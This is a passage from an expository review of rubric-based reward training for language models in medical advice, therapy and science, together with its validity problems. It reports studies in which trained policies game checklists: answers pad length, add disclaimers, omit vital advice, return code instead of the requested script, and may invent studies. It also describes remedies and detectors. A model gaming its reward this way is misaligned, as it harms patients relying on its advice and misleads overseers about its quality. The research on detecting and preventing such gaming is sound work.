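A judge misapplying the checklist can't explain this, because the panel applied the checklist itself and still preferred the trained model. The fault must lie either in the checklist's criteria or in the judgements made without it. A stronger training judge still reduced the decline in quality. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

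The reversal was milder on HealthBench questions. The same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and judgements with and without the checklist agreed on 58.5% of the questions with a clear winner, compared with 27.8% on the RubricHub questions. The physicians' better criteria may explain some of the closer agreement, but the model had not trained on them, so the smaller fall in quality must come from the questions, which drew shorter answers from the model.

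### Why adding more pays

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 checklist criteria into two groups. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer, or a particular style. Absence criteria require it to leave something out, such as a false statement. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Under HealthBench, where some criteria have negative points, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

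Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, as one would expect if the policy learns to add whatever is easiest.

During training, the policy writes each answer without access to the checklist. If a sentence has a one-in-five chance of meeting a criterion and almost no chance of losing a point, adding it raises the expected score, so training rewards answers with many such sentences. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

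Longer answers also contained more false claims. Among answers to the same question at different points in training, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more errors (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly varied with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more claims without becoming more careless about each one, so someone reading the answer for advice has more false claims to act on.

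Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not train a policy on a more balanced checklist to see whether the problem went away, and they ran each training set-up only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses some of these gaps. Its experiments used newer policies in two sizes, a different training judge and three runs of each set-up. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.6 on HealthBench's question-specific criteria and 54.1 on the criteria that physicians had agreed should apply across many conversations. Training on RubricHub raised the first score to 32.1 and cut the second to 26.0. Developers normally report the first score, so a published gain on HealthBench may well come with an unreported loss of this kind.

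In one example of the loss, the trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under such a reward, a policy can leave out the most important advice, mention one more drug, and still earn a higher reward.

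They disagree with Mahmoud and colleagues about the cause and blame the summing of criteria, which lets trivial points make up for a critical omission. When they kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only for whole groups of criteria, the score on the physicians' shared criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Cutting the answers' length by 42% raised it only to 27.1. So the summing matters, and length alone doesn't explain the damage. But 34.9 is still far below 54.1, so the checklists may also omit too much, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue. The two explanations are compatible, since a critical omission would matter less if the checklist also penalized its consequences.

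### Should we trust the judgement without the checklist?

The word "gaming" applies only if the overall judgement is right and the checklist is wrong. Language models supplied both, and no doctor compared the two sets of answers.

There is some reason to trust the checklist. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, made altered versions of them, and asked judges of various sizes to score both. Every judge picked the approved answer more often with a checklist than without one. The "rubric-free" comparison judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment were also given criteria. They were told to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and rate a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. Those are sensible criteria for medical advice, but they match almost exactly how the trained and untrained models differed.

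Overall judgements can also vary widely between judges. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a checklist. On science questions, one judge chose the untrained model's answers 90% of the time and the other 1%. On medical questions, both chose the untrained model's answers more often, at 94% and 66%.

The overall judgement still deserves more weight here, for a reason that has little to do with which method is better in general.

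Gunjal and colleagues tested their judges on edited answers, not on answers from a policy that had learned over thousands of attempts how to earn credit on a checklist. After such training, a measure the policy never trained on is usually more reliable. Scores on the physicians' shared criteria also fell, and those criteria are a checklist too, so the result does not depend on distrusting checklists in general.

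Doctors could settle the question by comparing trained and untrained answers without knowing which was which. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far, in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on heart questions from Gunjal and colleagues' collection, and its accuracy on heart-related HealthBench questions rose from 0.362 to 0.502. A practising clinician then rated 56 of its answers and found 34 acceptable. Eight could have caused serious or life-threatening harm if someone had acted on them without further advice. Only one answer contained an incorrect fact. The most common fault, in nine answers, was failing to ask for information the model needed, which is hard to fix by adding more to the answer. The clinician did not rate the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training made the answers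 safer.

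## Changing the rubric or the scoring to resist gaming

The medical experiments showed faults in both the judge and the checklist. During 2026, several teams tried to make rubric rewards harder to game by hiding some of the criteria, combining the scores differently, or repairing the rubric. Most report improvements, but many are small, and other language models did nearly all the measuring. A professional scale that has been rewritten is also no longer the one researchers validated.

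### Dropping criteria at random

A trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward at every training step as long as that criterion is being scored. For instance, opening every answer with a summary may satisfy "well-organized" whatever the answer is about. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable.

At each training step they removed a new random share of the criteria for each question, always keeping at least three, and computed the reward from the rest. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same reduced checklist, because GRPO compares those answers with each other. The judge still graded every criterion in one call, so the method required no extra computation. Tests used the full checklist.

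To see what happens without dropout, they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions from RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's kept rising.

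The next table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training, over steps 400 to 600. The science policies were trained on RubricHub's science questions and tested on a separate benchmark, ResearchQA.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
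| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline rather than preventing it. In medicine, the largest model's best score was almost the same with half the criteria dropped (31.5) as with none dropped (31.2). In science, the model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who could recognize the peak would do about as well without dropout by stopping training there, and the self-internalization gap is one possible signal of the peak.

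The medical gains may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same experiment. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model in science are harder to attribute to such variation. Yang and colleagues also tried five dropout rates on the 8B medical model and recommend 30% to 50%. The scores were 28.7 at 20%, 29.2 at 30%, 28.5 at 40%, 30.1 at 50% and 27.7 at 60%, so single runs can't reliably identify the best rate within that range.

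There is a statistical reason to expect dropout to discourage tricks. Let $c_k$ be the number of points by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion $k$. If training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the answer's total lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k c_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 2 points on each of three. With $f=0.5$, both have an average lead of 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3.0 for the first and 1.7 for the second. An answer that depends on one criterion gives a noisier signal, so the policy should learn from it more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

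The same arithmetic applies if that single criterion is a vital warning, so dropout might also slow learning of the most important item. They suggest exempting such criteria but did not test this. Dropout would probably do little to stop a policy that collects partial credit on many criteria at once.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria check the same thing, dropping half of all criteria independently removes all three only about one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similarly worded criteria and dropped whole groups. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs. In the earlier pair of runs, dropping whole groups scored lower, at 25.1 against 26.2.

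No form of dropout improves the criteria. For example, the checklist for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, requires the answer to use each of two medical synonyms for the injury at least twice. With half the criteria dropped, the policy still earns credit for that repetition at about half of the steps.

### Treating criteria as test questions

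A weighted sum gives the same reward to any two answers with the same number of points. Item response theory, an alternative from exam design, treats each response as evidence about the test-taker's underlying ability. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applied it to training.

Their model gives each criterion two parameters. The difficulty, $b_k$, is the quality level at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination, $a_k$, is how sharply that chance rises with quality. For an answer of quality $z$, the chance of meeting criterion $k$ is

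$$P_k(z)=\Phi\big(a_k(z-b_k)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A small network predicts both parameters from the wording of the question and the criterion, then adjusts its predictions as the judge delivers new verdicts. The reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, assuming beforehand that most answers are near zero:

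$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\left\{\sum_k\Big[s_k\log P_k(z)+(1-s_k)\log\big(1-P_k(z)\big)\Big]-\frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right\}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $\sigma$ sets how widely quality varies. The warfarin question can serve as an example, with invented parameters and $\sigma=1$.

| Criterion | Points | Difficulty | Discrimination | Answer E | Answer F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
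| Warns of bleeding | 5 | 0 | 2 | Met | Missed |
| Refers to a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | Missed | Met |
| Names signs of bleeding | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Missed | Met |

Both answers earn 5 of the 10 points, so a weighted sum gives each a reward of 0.5. The item response model estimates a quality of 0.21 for E and −0.21 for F. At quality 0.21, an answer has a 66% chance of giving the warning, a 73% chance of giving the referral and a 35% chance of naming the signs. E gives the warning but omits the other two, and the chance of that pattern is $0.66\times0.27\times0.65$, or about 12%. At quality −0.21, the chance is 8.5%. For F's pattern, the chance is 8.5% at quality 0.21 and about 12% at −0.21.

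The warning counts for more because it separates good answers from bad ones more sharply. The estimate doesn't use the 5 points the rubric assigns it. That could be a serious drawback for safety items. If a policy's chance of noticing a crisis has little to do with the quality of its sessions otherwise, the item will get a low discrimination and barely affect the reward, however important it is.

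In the main test, GPT-5.5 was the judge and Qwen3.5-4B the policy. Ordinary GRPO training raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets from 71.0% to 73.4%, and the item response reward raised it to 75.1%. The extra 1.7 points is substantial next to ordinary training's gain of 2.4, but the result comes from one training run per method. In tests with two other models, the item response reward was 0.2 points behind ordinary training on one and 0.1 points ahead on the other.

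The outcome is still the share of criteria met, so it can't show whether the policy games the checklist less. The typical answer was shorter than under ordinary training for every combination of dataset and model, which is some encouraging but indirect evidence that it does. Results were less reassuring in a test with artificial judging errors, where the new reward did better than a plain score when the errors affected particular criteria, but slightly worse when the judge was lenient towards longer answers.

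The method's clearest benefit may be that it requires less judging. The same parameters show which criteria would reveal most about the current answers, so the judge doesn't have to check them all. Yazdani and colleagues judged only half of the criteria and came within 0.1 points of ordinary training on the full rubric.

All of this assumes that the criteria reflect one underlying quality, and that each becomes easier to meet as that quality rises. It also assumes that, once quality is known, meeting one criterion doesn't make meeting another more or less likely. In their data, estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and most of the remaining dependence was between similarly worded criteria.

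Counselling skills may fit this model less well. In the motivational interviewing data, counsellors in low-quality sessions scored slightly higher on goal persistence than those in high-quality sessions. The model could at best treat such an item as almost irrelevant. A halo effect would cause the opposite problem, because the judge's scores would appear to reflect a single quality even if the performances did not.

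The dropout study also gives a reason for caution about favouring criteria that separate answers well. POW3R, an earlier method, gives more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differ most. Yazdani and colleagues found that it beat ordinary training, by 74.3% to 73.4%. In the dropout study, it scored 27.0% late in training, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training.

The first comparison used the kind of checklist the policy had trained on, while the second used different checklists and a judge not used in training. Perhaps putting extra weight on disputed criteria speeds up whatever the policy is learning, including ways to game the rubric. The dropout team tested a simplified version of POW3R in a single run, so the two results may also differ by chance.

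### Attacking the rubric before training

Neither dropout nor item response scoring can add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as one against skipping a warfarin dose. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts.

RubricArmor starts with a rubric drafted by a language model. An attacker then tries to write an answer that meets every criterion despite a serious flaw. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another checks that the flaw is real and matters. If both checks pass, a repair step rewrites the rubric. The system keeps the new version only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the rewrite has kept the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

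The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Unrepaired rubrics from a language model chose the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%, which suggests that models are not very good at criticizing a rubric in the abstract. The repairs barely lengthened the rubrics, which grew on one benchmark from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

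Three small models then trained on rubrics for 2,000 everyday questions, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Some margins were tiny. Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate was 42.4% with RubricArmor, 42.2% with the next-best method and 40.0% before training. RubricArmor led every comparison that adjusted for length or style, and Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less gaming. Direct evidence would need a second judge's scores throughout training, as in the dropout study.

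The same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fills every role except that of the judge that applies the criteria. A flaw it can't detect, such as an unusual drug interaction, would remain after all seven rounds.

### Changing the rubric as the policy learns

A policy may also find gaps in the criteria that no attacker thought of. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) revise the criteria during training. Before training, GPT-4.1, given the criteria, writes a reference answer to each question, and two other models filter out poor answers. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference and decides whether the policy met each credited criterion in substance or exploited its wording.

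If the judge finds a trick, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. Breaking any prohibition cuts the whole reward to zero:

$$R_{\text{veto}}=R\prod_{j\in B}s_j$$

where $B$ is the set of prohibitions and $s_j$ is 1 if the answer respects prohibition $j$. Credit elsewhere can't make up for a violation, as it can with TherapyGym's safety penalty. If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion. The policy meets the revised rubric when the same question next comes up, about 94 steps later.

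One user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the policy returned Python code. The criterion required only a script, so the code passed until CARE added a prohibition on programming scripts. CARE also changed a criterion that required detailed examples and studies on how music affects plants, so that it required at least two named studies or experiments. The prohibition closes a loophole, but the requirement for named studies may create one, because a model that can't look up the literature can invent two studies, and the judge may not detect them.

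The team trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, and Gemini 3 Pro compared its answers with the reference answers on 300 other questions. With fixed criteria, the model's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined, whereas with CARE it kept rising and reached 47%. Both halves of the method seem necessary. Sharpening alone brought fast gains that faded after about step 200, while repair alone kept the win rate fairly steady at a lower level.

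In an audit by Li and colleagues, people agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about gaming when it had a reference answer and 67.1% when it did not. CARE's win rate may overstate its performance, because the comparison is with the same kind of GPT-4.1 answer that shaped the criteria. But CARE also beat the other training methods on three separate benchmarks. One of those methods trained the model to imitate the reference answers directly, so access to GPT-4.1's work can't fully explain CARE's advantage.

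### Spotting gaming from the training record

Developers can also leave the rubric alone and watch for gaming. Wang and colleagues tested detection methods on training runs in which they had added artificial bonuses to a judge's score. They dated the start of gaming to the step by which scores with and without the bonus clearly differed and the rewarded feature had become common in top-scoring answers. Gaming appeared in six of eight combinations of dataset and bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478.

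Their detector is a language model agent that sees the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what is spreading, counts how often it appears at different steps, and then searches more closely around the steps where the count rises. The agent found all six cases, and its estimates of when they started were off by an average of 20 steps, at a cost of about five cents a run. General-purpose coding agents also found all six but estimated the starting points less accurately. A simple monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed three cases, even when it could see the scores.

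The agent was better at identifying when the gaming began than at explaining it. In a self-praise run, one version identified the start to within one step but described the trick as a formatting template, so a developer who trusted that description would have fixed the wrong problem.

All six test runs contained gaming, so we can't tell from them how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had one artificial bonus that changed the text in a recognizable way. Credit for partly met criteria, the most common error in the medical experiments, would be much harder to find by counting phrases.

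### Which remedies suit a professional instrument?

None of these teams tried its remedy on a therapy scale or a clinical examination, so we can only infer how well the remedies would work there. The main difficulty is keeping the validation evidence applicable. If a developer removes, rewrites or adds items on the CTRS, the threshold of 40 loses its meaning, and the evidence linking the score to patients' recovery no longer applies.

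Developers can avoid much of this conflict by separating the training reward from the final test. They can change the reward freely if trained raters later apply the original scale to new sessions. Dropout fits this arrangement well because the final test still uses the full scale, but it may suit a short scale less well. The medical checklists averaged about 30 criteria, many of them overlapping, while the CTRS has eleven items that mostly cover different things. If training dropped five of those items at random, guided discovery and cognitive-behavioural technique would both be missing in 18% of draws. TherapyGym's reward left both out every time. Training should probably never drop safety checks.

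Testers usually fit item response models to people, and an item's difficulty depends on who takes the test. A nervous medical student may forget to ask about allergies, but a language model can easily recite a long list of questions, so parameters estimated from students could mislead. If the parameters were fitted to the policy instead, they would change as it learned, and the same session could earn different rewards at different stages of training. The two-parameter model also handles only pass/fail items, while each CTRS item has seven levels.

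The conflict is greatest when the rubric itself is repaired. Adding a penalty or an item for suicide risk would fill an obvious gap in the CTRS, but it would also create a new instrument, even if every clinician approved. Continuous revision changes the instrument even more. CARE's training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, partly because the criteria had become stricter, so scores from different stages don't measure quite the same thing. Rewording an existing item is riskier than adding one because it loses the original score. Rewording can also improve agreement without improving validity, as may have happened when judges of motivational interviewing had to quote the words that kept the focus on change.

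Attacks on a scale could still be useful if the scale isn't repaired automatically. A developer could have a model write therapy sessions that score above 40 on the CTRS despite a serious fault, then ask clinicians which faults matter. The developer could add separate checks for those faults, leave the eleven CTRS items unchanged, and report the check results beside the CTRS total instead of merging them into it.

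Developers can also improve the judge without changing the rubric items. Scored examples can help, as they do for human raters. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five graded examples of chemistry answers, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, although 32 of its 819 decisions got worse. Their software also lets a judge mark a criterion as one it cannot assess. This option would suit the parts of the CTRS that mention tone of voice or non-verbal feedback. But skipping an item changes the total just as deleting it does, so the developer could no longer compare the result with 40.

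## How much of a rubric's validity carries over from people to models

People trust a professional scale because of several kinds of evidence, but only some still apply when a language model replaces the practitioner. Experts confirmed that the trained therapy chatbot and psychiatric interviewer had improved their scores on professional forms. But none of the training studies has shown that a higher rubric score makes a model more useful to real patients or students.

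### Four steps from a performance to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane divides the argument for trusting a score into four steps. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains them for medical teachers. Suppose a student takes a history from an actor with chest pain. An examiner turns what the student did into a score (scoring). The school adds up the scores from several stations and assumes the total reflects how the student would do at any station it might have set (generalization). It also assumes students who do well with actors do well with patients (extrapolation). Finally, it decides whether the student passes.

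The validity argument fails if any step fails, so Cook and Hatala advise testing the most doubtful assumption first. They accept that, in practice, everyone borrows validity evidence from similar situations. But when a developer uses the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) to train a chatbot, the therapist, the patient, the rater and the purpose all change.

Scoring has the most evidence behind it. In the psychiatric study, Schmidgall and colleagues compared the judge's and psychiatrists' total scores for interviews with human patients, and found a rank correlation of 0.58 for the trained model and 0.57 for the original. Training the model doesn't seem to have made the judge worse at predicting which of its interviews psychiatrists would rate highly. The weak judge in the medical experiments failed a similar check, because a growing share of the new credit it gave was wrong.

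Generalization should be the easiest step to test, since a developer can run the same policy on thousands of cases. But those cases need to vary in the ways that matter, and even a thousand patients simulated by one program may all respond to the same habits of speech. *It does not have to be either or!*, a paper on assessing medical competence, says that a test should use the stations that best represent its domain.

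A rubric is also a sample of the items its writers could have chosen to measure a quality. Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a particular rubric. Such overfitting would explain why a model trained on medical checklists could score higher on HealthBench's question-specific criteria but lower on the criteria physicians had agreed to apply across conversations.

There is little evidence on extrapolation to real practice. The psychiatric study came closest, with psychiatrists playing the patients. When the same judge scored both settings, the original model's scores on each case with simulated and human patients correlated at 0.68, compared with 0.43 for the trained model. The 95% intervals overlap, so the lower correlation may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the trained model had adapted to the simulator.

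The last step needs more evidence for some decisions than for others. To choose between two versions of a model, a developer needs only a score that ranks them correctly. Releasing one to patients also requires knowing how often it causes serious harm, which an average score can hide. This step is often weak in assessments of people too. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* (2026) describes a checklist for setting up a surgical robot. The evidence supported using it to give trainees feedback, but not to accredit them.

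Using a score as a reward is also a decision, repeated at every training update. Developers usually make this decision after checking only the first step.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main training study in each case: TherapyGym, Chen and colleagues' work on motivational interviewing, the psychiatric study, Jin and colleagues' essay-marking study, and Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments. It leaves out Kane's last step because none of these studies tested whether releasing the model would be a good decision.

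| Case | What the model produces | Final rater and instrument | Performance to score | Score to general ability | Ability to real practice | Qualities outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy | Conversation | Clinicians and models, same scale as the reward | Clinicians confirmed the gain | Gain held with new simulated patients | Not tested | Two items improved, but only the training judge scored them |
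| Motivational interviewing | One reply | A model, on the same two qualities as the training labels | People agreed with about three-quarters of sampled verdicts | New topics, but only single replies | Not tested | None |
| Psychiatric interviews | Conversation | Psychiatrists, on separate forms | Moderate agreement, weakest on management | Gain held across 60 varied cases | Psychiatrists as patients, no real ones | Few, because the forms overlap with the reward |
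| Essay marking | A mark and comments | Human marks, and a model for the comments | People supplied the marks | New essays on the same eight prompts | Not tested | Comments got worse when only the marks counted |
| Medical answers | One answer | Three models, with and without the checklist | Weak judge failed, strong judge mostly held up | New questions, including HealthBench | Not tested | Conciseness and accuracy fell |

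Final raters who use the same rubric as the reward can catch the judge's errors but not gaps in the rubric. This applies to clinicians who score with the CTRS, however expert they are. A separate instrument can reveal a gap only where its content differs from the training rubric's. The psychiatrists' forms overlap with that rubric, so both could have the same gap.

In the essay and medical studies, raters other than the training judge measured qualities the reward didn't cover, and those qualities got worse. Two studies are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a good reason to doubt reports that cover only the rewarded qualities.

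Conversations may be harder to game than single answers, because a patient who feels ignored can hold back facts the policy needs. The results fit this idea, since the worst damage was in the medical answers, which were single answers. But the medical study also used checklists that models had written, and no clinician rated its trained model's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked harder for damage than anyone else. We can't tell which of these differences explains the results.

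### When equal scores mean equal quality

To compare a chatbot's score with a human therapist's, we need measurement invariance, which means that equally good performances get the same scores on average, and with the same spread, in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues against testing AI with human tests, give the standard definition:

$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\,g)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

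Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the true quality and $g$ is the group. $F$ is the distribution of scores at a given level of quality. If we already know how good a session was, learning that a chatbot conducted it should not change the score we expect.

For a single item, they use a simple linear model:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the item's baseline score regardless of quality, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises with quality, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Invariance fails if any of these differs between people and models.

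A rubric for clinical interviews might include the item "Ends the interview with an accurate summary of what the patient said." A human clinician has to listen for an hour and remember the details to do this, and clinicians who can do that probably also notice inconsistencies, so meeting the item is evidence of other skills too. A language model has the whole transcript in its context and can summarize it accurately even if it asked no good questions.

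Suppose 80% of skilled clinicians and 20% of unskilled ones give an accurate summary. If we start with a 50% chance that a clinician is skilled, an accurate summary raises it to 80%. Now suppose training leads skilled models to give an accurate summary 99% of the time and unskilled ones 98%. An accurate summary then raises the chance that a model is skilled only from 50% to 50.3%. In the linear model, the item has a high intercept and a loading near zero.

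Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the testing company ETS, called this problem construct-irrelevant easiness in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). One example is a sight-reading test in which some musicians have already practised the piece. They play it well, but the examiner learns little about how well they read unfamiliar music. A policy that has conducted thousands of scored interviews is in a similar position.

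Some rubric items keep their value when applied to models. A warning that ibuprofen can cause bleeding with warfarin helps the user whoever writes it, and a patient may find a good summary useful even if it took no effort. Such warnings and summaries are part of good care. It is a mistake, though, to treat them as signs of attention or judgement in a model, because that link comes from how people learn and work. Validity should therefore carry over best for items that describe something useful in itself to the patient, provided the judge checks that the model did it.

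Researchers usually test invariance with confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates the intercepts and loadings in each group and compares them. None of the five training studies did this. The choice of human data could also affect the result, because Goldberg and colleagues found that CTRS items form different patterns within one therapist's sessions than across therapists. Twenty sessions by one policy are more like twenty sessions by one therapist than like sessions by twenty therapists, so the comparison should be with variation within a single therapist's work.

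Factor analysis also cannot distinguish higher quality from a change that makes every item easier for a model in proportion to the item's loading. To tell them apart, researchers need a measure of quality from outside the rubric, such as whether patients recover.

Developers can more easily check whether the judge's scores mean the same thing before and after training. In TherapyGym, the judge's average score was close to the clinicians' at both points. This supports comparing the two versions of the chatbot, but doesn't show that a chatbot scoring 40 is as good as a therapist scoring 40.

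### What a reliability of 0.59 would deliver

With purely random error, as in the simple case that Gao and colleagues considered, a reliability of 0.59 means that 0.59 of an apparent gain is real. To see when this holds, let the observed score be $X=T+e$, where $T$ is true quality and $e$ is an independent error that averages zero. If both are normally distributed, the expected true quality of a performance that scores $x$ is

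$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid X=x]=\mu+r\,(x-\mu),\qquad r=\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

where $\mu$ is the population average and $r$ is the reliability.

Suppose sessions at a clinic average 30 on the CTRS, and a supervisor picks a group of high-scoring sessions that average 40. With a reliability of 0.59, the expected true average of the group is $30+0.59\times10=35.9$, so only 5.9 of the 10 extra points are real. The rest is luck, because a session is more likely to get a high score if the rater happened to be generous.

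Under the normality assumption, the fraction is the same at every score, but without it the fraction can vary with the score. If a judge is usually accurate but occasionally makes very large mistakes, the highest scores may mostly reflect those mistakes.

This calculation applies to choosing from a fixed set of performances. Training produces new ones, so the fraction of the gain that is real becomes

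$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta T+\Delta e}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the change in average true quality and $\Delta e$ is the change in average error, both measured on fresh outputs. If the errors still average zero after training, $\Delta e$ is zero and the entire gain is real. Random errors slow learning but largely cancel out over thousands of sessions, and the policy can become better than anything in the original set, so training can do better than 0.59.

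A rubric score tracks quality less well if the policy learns what makes the judge err. Suppose the average score rises by 10 points because quality rises by 3 and the judge's error rises by 7. The fraction of the gain that reflects quality is then 0.3. If quality falls by 2 while the error rises by 12, the score still rises by 10, but the fraction is −0.2.

We can roughly estimate this fraction by using experts' ratings in place of true quality. It was close to 1 in TherapyGym and about 0.87 in the psychiatric study, though the judge and the psychiatrists used different forms. In the medical run with the weak judge, it was close to zero for gains late in training, based on the panel's scores. None of these figures accounts for gaps that the experts' or panel's instrument shares with the reward.

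A language model's errors are often systematic. If a judge is consistent but often wrong, as GPT-4o was about the medical students' interviews, repeating its ratings would make it look extremely reliable. But a policy can learn to exploit an error that recurs whenever the same feature appears.

The reliability of 0.59 is also specific to one group of therapists and raters. Cook and Hatala note that reliability is typically lower when test takers are more alike. In the clinic example, the error variance is $0.41\times64=26.2$. If the true quality of the sessions in one GRPO group has a standard deviation of only 2 points and the error variance stays the same, the reliability within the group is $4/(4+26.2)=0.13$. About seven-eighths of the variance in the scores that determine which sessions training reinforces would then be error.

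### Human instruments or tests made for AI?

Established instruments such as the CTRS have advantages. The CTRS describes its scoring levels, so a clinician who disagrees with a score can point to the reason. Raters can train on the scale, and its reliability is modest but known, unlike a new scale's. Developers can also use the same form to compare a chatbot with human therapists, which matters if patients are choosing between them.

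Sühr and colleagues think this last comparison is a mistake unless researchers first show that the test measures the same thing in models as in people. They liken it to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead.

There are two objections to assuming that a rubric's validity carries over from people to models. One is that test developers choose and calibrate items on a human population, which doesn't include language models. The other is that the quality being measured may be different in a model or may not exist in one.

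Their clearest example is a personality questionnaire answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Some items are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that gives the same answer to every item can therefore score near the middle of the scale, where human averages also tend to be, and its profile can look human even though its answers don't depend on what the items say.

The example is less damaging for competence rubrics, because a personality questionnaire relies on what the test-taker reports, while a therapy rater can read what the therapist did. Much of the argument is also about human traits such as intelligence and personality. A developer can say that psychiatrists rated an interview as thorough without claiming that the model has any such trait. The argument applies again if the developer concludes from "this session scored 40" that "this is a competent therapist", because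 competence includes skills the session didn't test.

Sühr and colleagues want tests designed for AI, but they admit that the foundations for such tests are missing. Nobody has settled whether to treat a model as an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals. Models also change so fast that a test calibrated on this year's models may not fit next year's. But researchers can run experiments on models that they can't run on people, such as changing one detail of a question and asking the same model again.

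Tests made for AI often have little evidence of validity themselves. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the definitions the papers gave for the abilities they tested, 47.8% were contested.

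Bean and colleagues also explain how borrowing from human exams can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on them and still fail with larger numbers. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, although small changes in wording can affect a model's answer. A therapy scale could have similar blind spots, since nobody would design one to check whether a therapist gives opposite advice when a patient rephrases a worry.

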